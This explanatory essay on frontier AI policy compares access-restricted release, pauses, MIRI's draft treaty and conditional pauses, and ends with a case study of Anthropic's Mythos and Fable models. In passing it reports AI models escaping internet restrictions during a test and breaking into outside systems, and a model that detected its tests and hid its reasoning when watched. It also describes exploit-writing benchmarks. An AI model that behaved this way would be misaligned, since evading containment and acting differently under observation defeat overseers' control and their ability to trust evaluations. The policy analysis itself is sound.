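# Rules that test frontier AI for catastrophic capabilities and restrict public access instead of halting development

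## What these rules do and how they differ from a pause

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write software, work through problems in most sciences and carry out long tasks on a computer, but some of the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Some laws and proposals address this danger when a model is released to the public. Companies may keep building stronger models, but before general release, when any customer can get the model, someone must test it for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. The results determine how widely the company may offer the model and with what protections. "Catastrophe" covers mass casualties and very large damage, and each law sets its own threshold.

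Schemes of this kind differ a good deal in detail, but a complete one has five steps:

1. Coverage: decide which models the rule applies to.
2. Testing: find out what those models can do.
3. Threshold: compare the results with a predefined limit.
4. Access: settle who may use the model and with which safeguards.
5. Enforcement: make the company comply.

### One model through the five steps

Suppose a company has just finished training an imaginary model called Heron, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations).

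That number determines whether the rules cover a model. Nobody can list a model's abilities before testing it, but a developer can calculate the size of a training run before it starts, and larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. Lawmakers therefore use training computation as a stand-in for capability. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested about 10^26 FLOP as a first filter. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP and adds a test of company size, which a developer meets with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. Heron's developer, a large company, meets both tests, but hardly any others do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only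 once or twice a year.

Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, and a fixed threshold can both catch ordinary models and miss dangerous ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that training runs for leading models have doubled in size about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more ordinary models over time. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers before replying. Existing thresholds ignore the computation spent on answering. Regulators also rely on figures that developers report themselves. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose using training compute to set the minimum level of control and better evidence to decide the rest. That seems right,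 because training compute is a reasonable basis for choosing whose models to test but doesn't reliably show how dangerous those models are.

Better evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something catastrophic or help a person do it. Testers might give Heron virology laboratory problems, ask it to find and exploit flaws in real software, and check whether it deceives them. Anderljung and colleagues would call a capability dangerous only if access to it significantly raises the risk above what people could cause without it, so providing a fact found in any chemistry textbook does not qualify. The testers might find that Heron is good at designing vaccines and, through much the same skill, at predicting which variants of a pathogen would escape vaccine immunity.

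A regulator can learn more from a bad result of this sort than from a clean one, because nobody can test for every task and users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release. Simply asking earlier language models to reason step by step improved their answers. Fine-tuning (further training on specialised data) and new software tools can have a similar effect. Anderljung and colleagues therefore proposed repeating a lighter version of the assessment every three months or so while a model is in use.

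The threshold turns a finding into an obligation. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives a typical one: if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, then consumers must have no easy way to draw that help from it. People who disagree about how near such a model is can still agree on the conditional, and that accounts for much of its political appeal. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four bands of risk:

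| Assessed risk | What follows |
|---|---|
| No severe risk | No extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Limits on passing the model's parameters to high-risk parties; careful monitoring |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | Release with strong safeguards, such as identity checks, limits on fine-tuning or a ban on certain applications |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | No release; protection against theft; possible deletion |

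Heron has severe risks and safe uses, so the company may sell it with the dangerous part of virology closed to the public. The company trains the model to refuse requests about that part and adds a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. Both can fail, because some users look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Vaccine laboratories can apply for trusted access, a version with fewer safeguards for vetted users. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares the vetting to the identity checks that banks run. It also notes that when banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split theirs into smaller ones. A malicious user of Heron could likewise break a weapons project into harmless-looking questions.

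Several proposals turn this split into a general system. Toh and Jain would have regulators run three tiers: modest teaching models that anyone may download, research models whose users register, and frontier models that only vetted organisations may use, on the developer's or a host's computers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which concerns cybersecurity, suggests classifiers that unlock risky functions only for authorised researchers. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, would give defenders of critical infrastructure first access to a new model. A defender who finds a flaw early can repair it before attackers have the same tool.

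All of this assumes that outsiders never get a copy of Heron. If the company publishes the parameters, or weights, Heron becomes an open-weight model, which anyone can run and alter. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Tests of the original are weak evidence about the altered copies, and the company cannot recall them.

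A regulator can enforce these rules by punishing a company after a bad release or by requiring a licence before any release. Timing is the main consideration when a harm could spread fast. The penalties Anthropic lists are fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the fault and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Other proposals are much weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines one from OpenAI under which the evaluator could not block a release, so the finding about Heron would be only advisory.

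### The same model under other rules

A pause, a mandated stop to training more capable models, would take effect before any of these steps. If Heron's training run exceeded the permitted size, Heron would not exist, so nobody could steal or misuse it, and no laboratory could use it to design vaccines. A pause also depends less on testing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) bases its trigger on the amount of computation used in training because capability tests miss failures that nobody thought to look for.

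A transparency law would let the company train Heron and decide on its release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's study of state and international rules, reports that most such frameworks ask developers to assess dangerous capabilities, plan how to reduce the risks and publish at least part of the plan. Many also require developers to report serious incidents, within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. The public would probably learn that Heron has a virology problem, but the company would still choose what to do about it, because no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group ARI.

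A rule on uses imposes duties that depend on where a model is used. A hospital that diagnoses patients with Heron would have to check its accuracy, and a police force might need permission to use it at all. The stranger at home who asks about immune escape works in no regulated sector, so these duties would not apply, and someone planning an attack would not seek a permit. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared rules on models with rules on uses, taking California's SB 1047 as its example of the first and Texas's HB 1709 as its example of the second. It also considered rules for the company as a whole, which could cover problems that neither kind of bill handles well, such as an insider sabotaging a developer's safety systems.

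### Restricting first and relaxing later

Advocates of access rules often call them conservative, meaning that when the evidence is uncertain, access starts narrow and widens as evidence comes in. For a model with no proven danger but real uncertainty, Anderljung and colleagues suggested restrictions during a monitoring period of perhaps 12 months, after which the model could move to the unrestricted band if no clear evidence of severe risk had appeared. Toh and Jain would give a system not yet shown to be safe the narrowest access its tier allows.

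Anthropic has voluntarily done something similar. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse before it knew whether the model needed them. It reserved the option, in *Activating ASL3 Protections*, of removing them if later tests showed they were unnecessary. It launched Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. A revised classifier later cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

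This caution hinders legitimate users. Until the revision, people asking Fable 5 about lab results or symptoms often got the weaker model, and professional biologists still could not use it for drug development afterwards. Restricting access also limits what developers learn, because wide use has been one of the main ways they find out what their models can do. A year without incidents among a few hundred vetted users is weaker evidence of safety than a year without incidents among millions. Sexton wants every decision to block or release a model to be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. An expiry date forces regulators to review a decision, but it does not give them the evidence they lack. Publishing the weights is the only way of relaxing restrictions that nobody can reverse, so a conservative rule would leave it until last.

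### The argument in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in 2023 with more than twenty authors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It starts from three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and capabilities spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. It proposes safety standards, reporting duties to give regulators a view into development, and some means of compelling compliance, possibly a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps another to develop one. It is wary of licensing, its strongest suggestion, because licensing the models of 2023 could have burdened developers out of proportion to the risk, and a regulator without expertise could fall under the influence of the companies it regulates.

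Meanwhile, companies were writing scaling policies, which are public commitments to test models as they grow and to hold back if protections fall behind. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano supported these policies but said they could not replace regulation. He argued that some companies would never adopt one, that nobody would adequately oversee those that did, and that the public should demand more safety than developers would volunteer. Christiano thought that a global, enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk further, but that it would have major drawbacks and be very difficult politically. He also thought a pause in the West alone might push development into countries with laxer rules.

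Christiano also guessed that very good policies could cut the risk tenfold. One reader found that implausible, because a delay of a few years would not solve the problem if making AI safe is very hard. The reply was that in that case, good policies backed by international regulation would force a much longer pause. So a conditional rule can become a pause when the required protections do not exist, but only if its conditions apply to training. A rule that governs only release would leave the company free to train Heron's successor.

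Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that focus mainly on disclosure. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Center for American Progress describes these steps as licensing without a statute.

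### The case for gating access, and two doubts

Training a frontier model is so expensive that few can do it, but running one is cheap, so far more people could misuse a model than could make one. The case for restricting general release is that it would give those people access. The restriction preserves most of the benefits of development, since vaccine laboratories and safety researchers can still work with Heron. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which regulators restrict for safety without stopping anyone from designing new ones. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has an interest in rules that let development continue. But he also concedes that the comparison may stop holding, and that future systems could be more like nuclear material and need harsher measures.

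Restricting public release may not address the risks of internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside its own company. Heron might spend months writing code and running experiments there before anyone applies to release it. Thieves could steal it in that time, and the risk of a model escaping human control depends little on how many customers it has. Anderljung and colleagues gave this problem in 2023 as a reason to consider licences for development as well as for release.

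The other doubt is about competition. A company that holds Heron back may lose customers to a rival with looser safeguards, and a government that requires strict safeguards may lose business to other countries. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues noted that others commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one to two years. If that holds for Heron, restricting it gives people a year or two to repair software and prepare vaccines. After that, the restrictions protect the public only if the developers who have caught up face similar rules.

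## A treaty to halt development, and why a pause is politically hard

A worldwide halt would stop all developers at once, so none could catch up while a rival paused. The idea first gained wide public attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory stopped.

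### The draft treaty

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, published a much more detailed plan, a draft treaty in fifteen articles. The treaty is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, until someone knows how to do so safely. Its premise, according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, is that building such a system with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Readers who think that risk is near zero will find almost all of the draft excessive.

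The United States and China would join first and form an Executive Council that decides unanimously, and other countries would join later. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect sites and adjust the limits on training. The limits in the 2026 summary are the same as in the original:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with code and data; approval by US and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only |
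| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

These numbers are low. Heron, at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would be at 200 times the ban's threshold, and by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. The drafters chose a figure below the compute used to train the leading models of the day, to leave a margin for better training methods.

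Companies could keep running their existing models, and hospitals and programmers could keep using them, provided inspectors could confirm that the companies were not also using the chips to train new models.

A limit on computation would not stay effective for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what had once taken 10^25 after a little over two years, and what had taken 10^26 after a little over four. The treaty would therefore also require members to control or ban research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. The drafters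 estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to do the restricted research, few enough for governments to know who most of them are.

Verification relies mainly on hardware. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building within 120 days. This threshold follows from the training limits. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10^24. A small undeclared cluster could therefore do very little forbidden training. In declared buildings, inspectors might measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the work to check that the operator had described it honestly. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch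 the chips off.

Countries that stayed out would, by default, get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members. If one of them began working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A member could leave with a year's notice but would have to give up or disable its large clusters first. The terms are this severe because they rest on the premise that a superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, so one country outside the treaty is enough to defeat it.

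### Why governments have not agreed to stop

The treaty's drafters conceded in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign it. The subject drew much more attention in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop the means to "pace" automated AI development, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* That month OpenAI's models got past internet restrictions during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

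On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. He said explicitly that he did not mean halting training. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all backed him, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

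President Trump rejected the idea the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). If he is right, stopping is a mistake whatever China does, because America would either lose the race or give up one it could have won. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium on similar grounds. MIRI argues that a country that builds a superintelligence and then loses control of it has won nothing, so both governments would do best if both stopped. On this view, each would still need proof that the other had stopped, but neither would gain from cheating. Much of the argument over a pause depends on which view a government believes, and so far neither Washington nor Beijing has acted as if it believed MIRI's.

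Amodei has partly changed his position. In January he still thought slowing down was impossible because autocracies would continue, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (2026). Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that by September he wanted a slowdown, but only as large as the American lead allows, and wanted to protect that lead by continuing to deny China advanced chips. This condition makes it easier to win support for the proposal in Washington but harder in Beijing. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

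Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, going by public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* draws on an estimate that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. Chinese developers seem to close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. That is a good argument for slowing by some months without a treaty, but it doesn't apply to a halt that could last decades, so MIRI's plan still needs China to sign.

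Advocates of a treaty would use the chip supply to hold the United States and China to it. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Most AI chips are Nvidia designs that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. He was arguing for export controls, but the same concentrated supply would let treaty members cut off a country that refused to join.

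Critics doubt that anyone could check compliance. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* objects that an AI project gives off nothing a satellite can detect and that no inspector could cover a country of China's size, so an agreement would in practice slow only the United States. This overstates the problem, because a site with 100,000 H100s has a large building and a very large electricity supply, and the drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find sites a tenth that size. They are much less confident about clusters of 1,000 chips, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

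Either government could veto a short-notice inspection of its own sites, because the Executive Council starts with two members and must approve each such inspection unanimously. The draft relies on spying, satellites and whistleblowers, who would get asylum, to make up for this weakness.

Events have also weakened one of the draft's assumptions. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models could do little to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could allow their use and focus on training. They warned that models able to automate AI research would need controls on their use as well. Amodei now says progress has sped up since the summer of 2026 mainly because AI is helping to build AI. Inspectors would therefore have to tell whether a model is writing ordinary software or working on a better training method, which is much harder than telling whether a cluster is being used for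 training.

A halt would also hurt investors, who have paid for data centres in the expectation of selling models that do not exist yet. They would still owe the loans but would not have those models to sell. The chips would keep some value because they could still run existing systems. Chipmakers might do worse, because the draft bans the design of more efficient AI chips and lets the council cap annual production. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed the risks of AI as overblown. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The losses would fall on a few companies with strong reasons to lobby, while the benefit would be spread thinly over everyone. The drafters suggest that the US government could take over chips by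 eminent domain, which requires compensation, so taxpayers would bear part of the loss.

A company can pause briefly on its own. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. A long pause is harder while competitors keep going. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told executives asking for a slowdown to go ahead and slow down without asking anyone's permission, but they were asking because they wanted their rivals to slow down too.

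A pause would also hurt ordinary people immediately. A cancer patient whose treatment comes two years late can complain to a member of Congress. If a pause prevents a catastrophe, nobody can identify the people it saved, or even prove that there would have been any. People also disagree about how large the danger is. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%, while Trump calls the fear a hoax. Sacks suspects the companies of wanting rules that would hamper newer rivals. MIRI's drafters answer that even a 10% chance of extinction should justify stopping, and few people would board an aircraft on those odds. But this persuades only those who accept the estimate, and there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate one.

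Public opinion is more favourable to slowing AI than the legislative record suggests. Two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, according to Rodriguez. That falls short of support for a ban at 10^24 FLOP, and people may hold this view because they worry about jobs or electricity bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so few senators wanted to shield the industry from state regulation. In September 2026 the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, demanded immediate action on AI, and Representative Ro Khanna went further and called for a full pause on self-improving AI.

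Two months later the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. Voters backed restrictions on data centres in almost all of those measures, mostly because of utility bills, water and pollution. A coalition against data centres might slow AI development by accident, but it has not asked for a treaty with China. Trump would also have to sign any bill, unless Congress had the votes to override his veto.

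MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, after a crisis or near miss. It therefore sketches a path in stages: the two countries start tracking chips, notify each other of large training runs, test ways of verifying limits, and only then agree to the limits. They have moved slightly in this direction. In November 2024 the two countries agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline doesn't reduce either side's capabilities, though, so it is weak evidence that either would accept a limit that did.

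Finally, nobody has agreed on what would end a pause. The 2023 letter set a minimum of six months, and Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. The treaty has no expiry date, and its drafters leave the exact conditions for lifting it open. They suggest a safety field with years of success, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project monitored worldwide. Reasonable people could argue for a decade over whether any of these conditions had been met. Changing the treaty also requires a unanimous vote of the Executive Council, so either China or the United States could keep the halt in force after the other wanted to lift it. A company or government asked to accept such a pause has good reason to treat it as permanent and will oppose it on that basis.

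### Whether a pause would make things worse

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". These are separate claims, because a policy can be right even if it is impossible to pass. Everything in the previous part concerns feasibility. The claim that a pause is undesirable would matter even if every government were ready to sign a treaty.

One of Amodei's reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This is a strong objection to a pause in democracies alone, which could hand the lead to governments with less scrutiny and perhaps less interest in safety. It is much weaker against a treaty that also stops China. China could still cheat, so the objection would then depend on whether compliance can be verified.

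In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued more broadly that safety research advances by working with the most advanced models, so halting their development would also slow the work meant to make them safe. Amodei held a similar view of the 2023 proposal. He compares studying the models of that time for alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He has changed his mind about slowing down because current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, which gives researchers plenty to study. By the same reasoning, a pause would be more useful now than in 2023 because researchers could spend it studying the models they already have, although they would still have to guess about problems that appear only in stronger ones.

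Belrose also warned that if chips and ideas accumulate during a pause, developers could jump several steps at once when it ends, leaving less time to adapt than steady progress would have. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by restricting research and chip production as well as training. But existing chips would remain, and the drafters acknowledge that a country breaking the treaty might need little time to build something dangerous. Raising the limit gradually at the end of the pause would help with a lawful restart, but not if a country abandoned the treaty.

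A long halt would also delay medicines and other benefits. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Rodriguez replies that existing models, which people have barely begun to use, could transform medicine and science without any successor. That reduces the loss but does not remove it, since some cures may need abilities that today's models lack. How much this loss counts against a pause depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Years of delayed medicine seem far too great a loss if the risk is one in a thousand, but easily worth accepting if it is one in five.

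The hardest objection to answer may be that the draft would give governments dangerous powers. To enforce it, they would have to monitor data centres, track researchers, ban publications and possibly attack foreign facilities. A government could misuse all of these powers, and a strike on another nuclear power's data centre could start a war. The drafters accept that the powers are open to abuse, but think the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it. They would allow force only as a last resort and have the council review its use afterwards. These limits seem unreliable, because the council's two members are also the two countries best able to use force.

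### Pauses that start on a condition

Several proposals would make a halt depend on evidence. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2023 for conditional pauses, in which developers continue until a specified warning sign appears, then stop. This avoids the downsides of a halt before there is a known danger. MIRI's drafters object that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will emerge, so developers might pass the danger point before any test detected it.

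Recent testing gives that objection some support. Rodriguez reports that about half the time, OpenAI's Astra detected that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers said they could not tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A conditional pause would need a rule for such unclear results. If they count as passes, the pause may never begin, and if they count as failures, it might begin immediately.

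*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes how several companies could stop together. If Heron failed a test for helping to make biological weapons, its developer would pause the relevant work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work of their own. They would study the ability, put precautions in place, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The paper describes four versions, which differ in what makes the companies comply: public pressure, an agreement among developers, an auditor they all hire, or the law. Because everyone pauses, a developer that reports a danger does not fall behind its competitors.

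Their scheme conflicts with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back products. Amodei faced the same problem and asked the US government to consider waivers, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). A law requiring a pause would avoid this conflict, but Congress would have to pass it.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has a narrower proposal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. If a developer crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that even this would do more good than harm, and mainly want the government to prepare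 so that it has the option.

Amodei's November proposals for legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with testing, audits and outside evaluators working inside companies. Enforcing a speed limit requires measuring progress, and Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. MIRI's limit on computation is cruder, but inspectors can check it by counting operations.

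### When an access rule becomes a pause

If a regulator finds Heron's safeguards too weak and blocks its general release, the company can still train a successor. ChinaTalk does not count holding models back for longer testing as pacing, because the delay does not slow the growth of capabilities.

If the regulator also forbids the company to use Heron for AI research, progress may slow, perhaps a good deal, but engineers can still build the successor with older tools. The access rule becomes a pause when the regulator forbids training the successor until Heron's safeguards are adequate. At first the pause applies to one company, but if the finding binds every developer with a similar model, it becomes a legally binding version of the coordinated pause that Alaga and Schuett describe.

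A rule that restricts only release can have some of the effect of a pause, because developers fund training partly from sales and partly from investors who expect future sales. If a regulator refused to allow a model's release for two years, a small company might be unable to train a larger one. But a company with a rich parent or a profitable search engine could carry on, so a regulator could not rely on such a rule to bring about a pause.

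A testing requirement can also halt development if developers cannot meet its standard of proof. For example, a law could allow training runs of any size once the developer has shown that its current model does not behave differently when tested. The law would contain no ban or FLOP limit, and its sponsors could truthfully call it a testing requirement. But a developer whose model recognised half its tests, as Astra did, could not meet the standard and would have to stop training until someone invented a better test.

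## Claude Mythos and Fable: one model, two levels of access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general release, although no law required it to restrict access. The model is general-purpose, but it was far better than its predecessors at breaking into computers. Selected organisations could use it, and only for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's tests, states that the company's scaling policy did not require this restriction. Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned behaviour and automated AI research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. A law that copied the policy's thresholds would therefore probably have let the company sell Mythos Preview to anyone. Anthropic could also have lifted the restriction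 at any time.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named the restricted release Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

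The purpose was to give defenders a head start. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare the model to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. The Anthropic team expects AI models to become one too eventually, after a transition in which attackers could have the advantage if developers release models carelessly.

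By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, the slow part was checking, reporting and repairing the flaws. A head start helps only as much as people use it to make repairs, so a longer one would have done little for a project with no one free to write patches.

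### Tests of the model's hacking skills

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner would not allow. Mythos Preview was good at both finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), its testers were most worried that it could also combine partial exploits into a complete attack.

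Anthropic compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, its best earlier model:

| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from a description, one attempt each | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits | 2 exploits in several hundred attempts | 181 exploits |
| OSS-Fuzz | Cause the worst possible crash in about 1,000 open-source projects, graded from tier 1 to tier 5 | 1 crash at tier 3, none higher | 10 crashes at tier 5, full control of the program |

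A fourth test, Cybench, consists of puzzles from hacking competitions. Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts, so Cybench can no longer show which leading model is better.

The Firefox test shows the largest jump, but it was easier than attacking a real browser. The model received 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, and had five attempts at each. To succeed, it had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which JavaScript alone cannot do. The testers had removed defences including the browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain this kind of attack. Almost every success used the same two bugs. When the testers removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four bugs, while Opus 4.6 used one.

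The team also ran the model on real software. Each copy received a program's source code and a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw, and worked in an isolated environment without internet access. The copies examined different files, starting with those the model had ranked as most likely to contain bugs, and a final copy checked whether each finding was real and important. One finding was a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The team's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

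Nobody had known about these flaws, so the model could not have memorised them, which makes them better evidence of skill than CyberGym. They were harder for outsiders to check, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them when Anthropic published its results, and describing the others would have helped attackers. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

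External testers used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker must break into step by step. One range simulated a company with no active defences and hardly any monitoring. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which would take an expert more than ten hours. The model failed on a range that imitated industrial equipment, and it could not find a new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. The testers concluded that it could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks by itself. They treated this as a minimum because its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

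The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and also found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models, according to OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, as sceptics point out. This weakens the case for restricting Mythos Preview, since attackers might have got much the same help elsewhere. However, the two models may not have been equally good at building exploits, which benchmarks like Cybench measure poorly.

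### The split of 9 June

Nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released a newer model of the same class in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed, for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the two share the same weights, so they differ only in their safeguards.

Access also varies by subject. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards still in place. A vaccine researcher doesn't need to write exploits, for example, so separate versions give each group fewer dangerous capabilities than a single unrestricted version would.

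Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public release. Anthropic says this changed because it built better ones. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

### What happens to a blocked request

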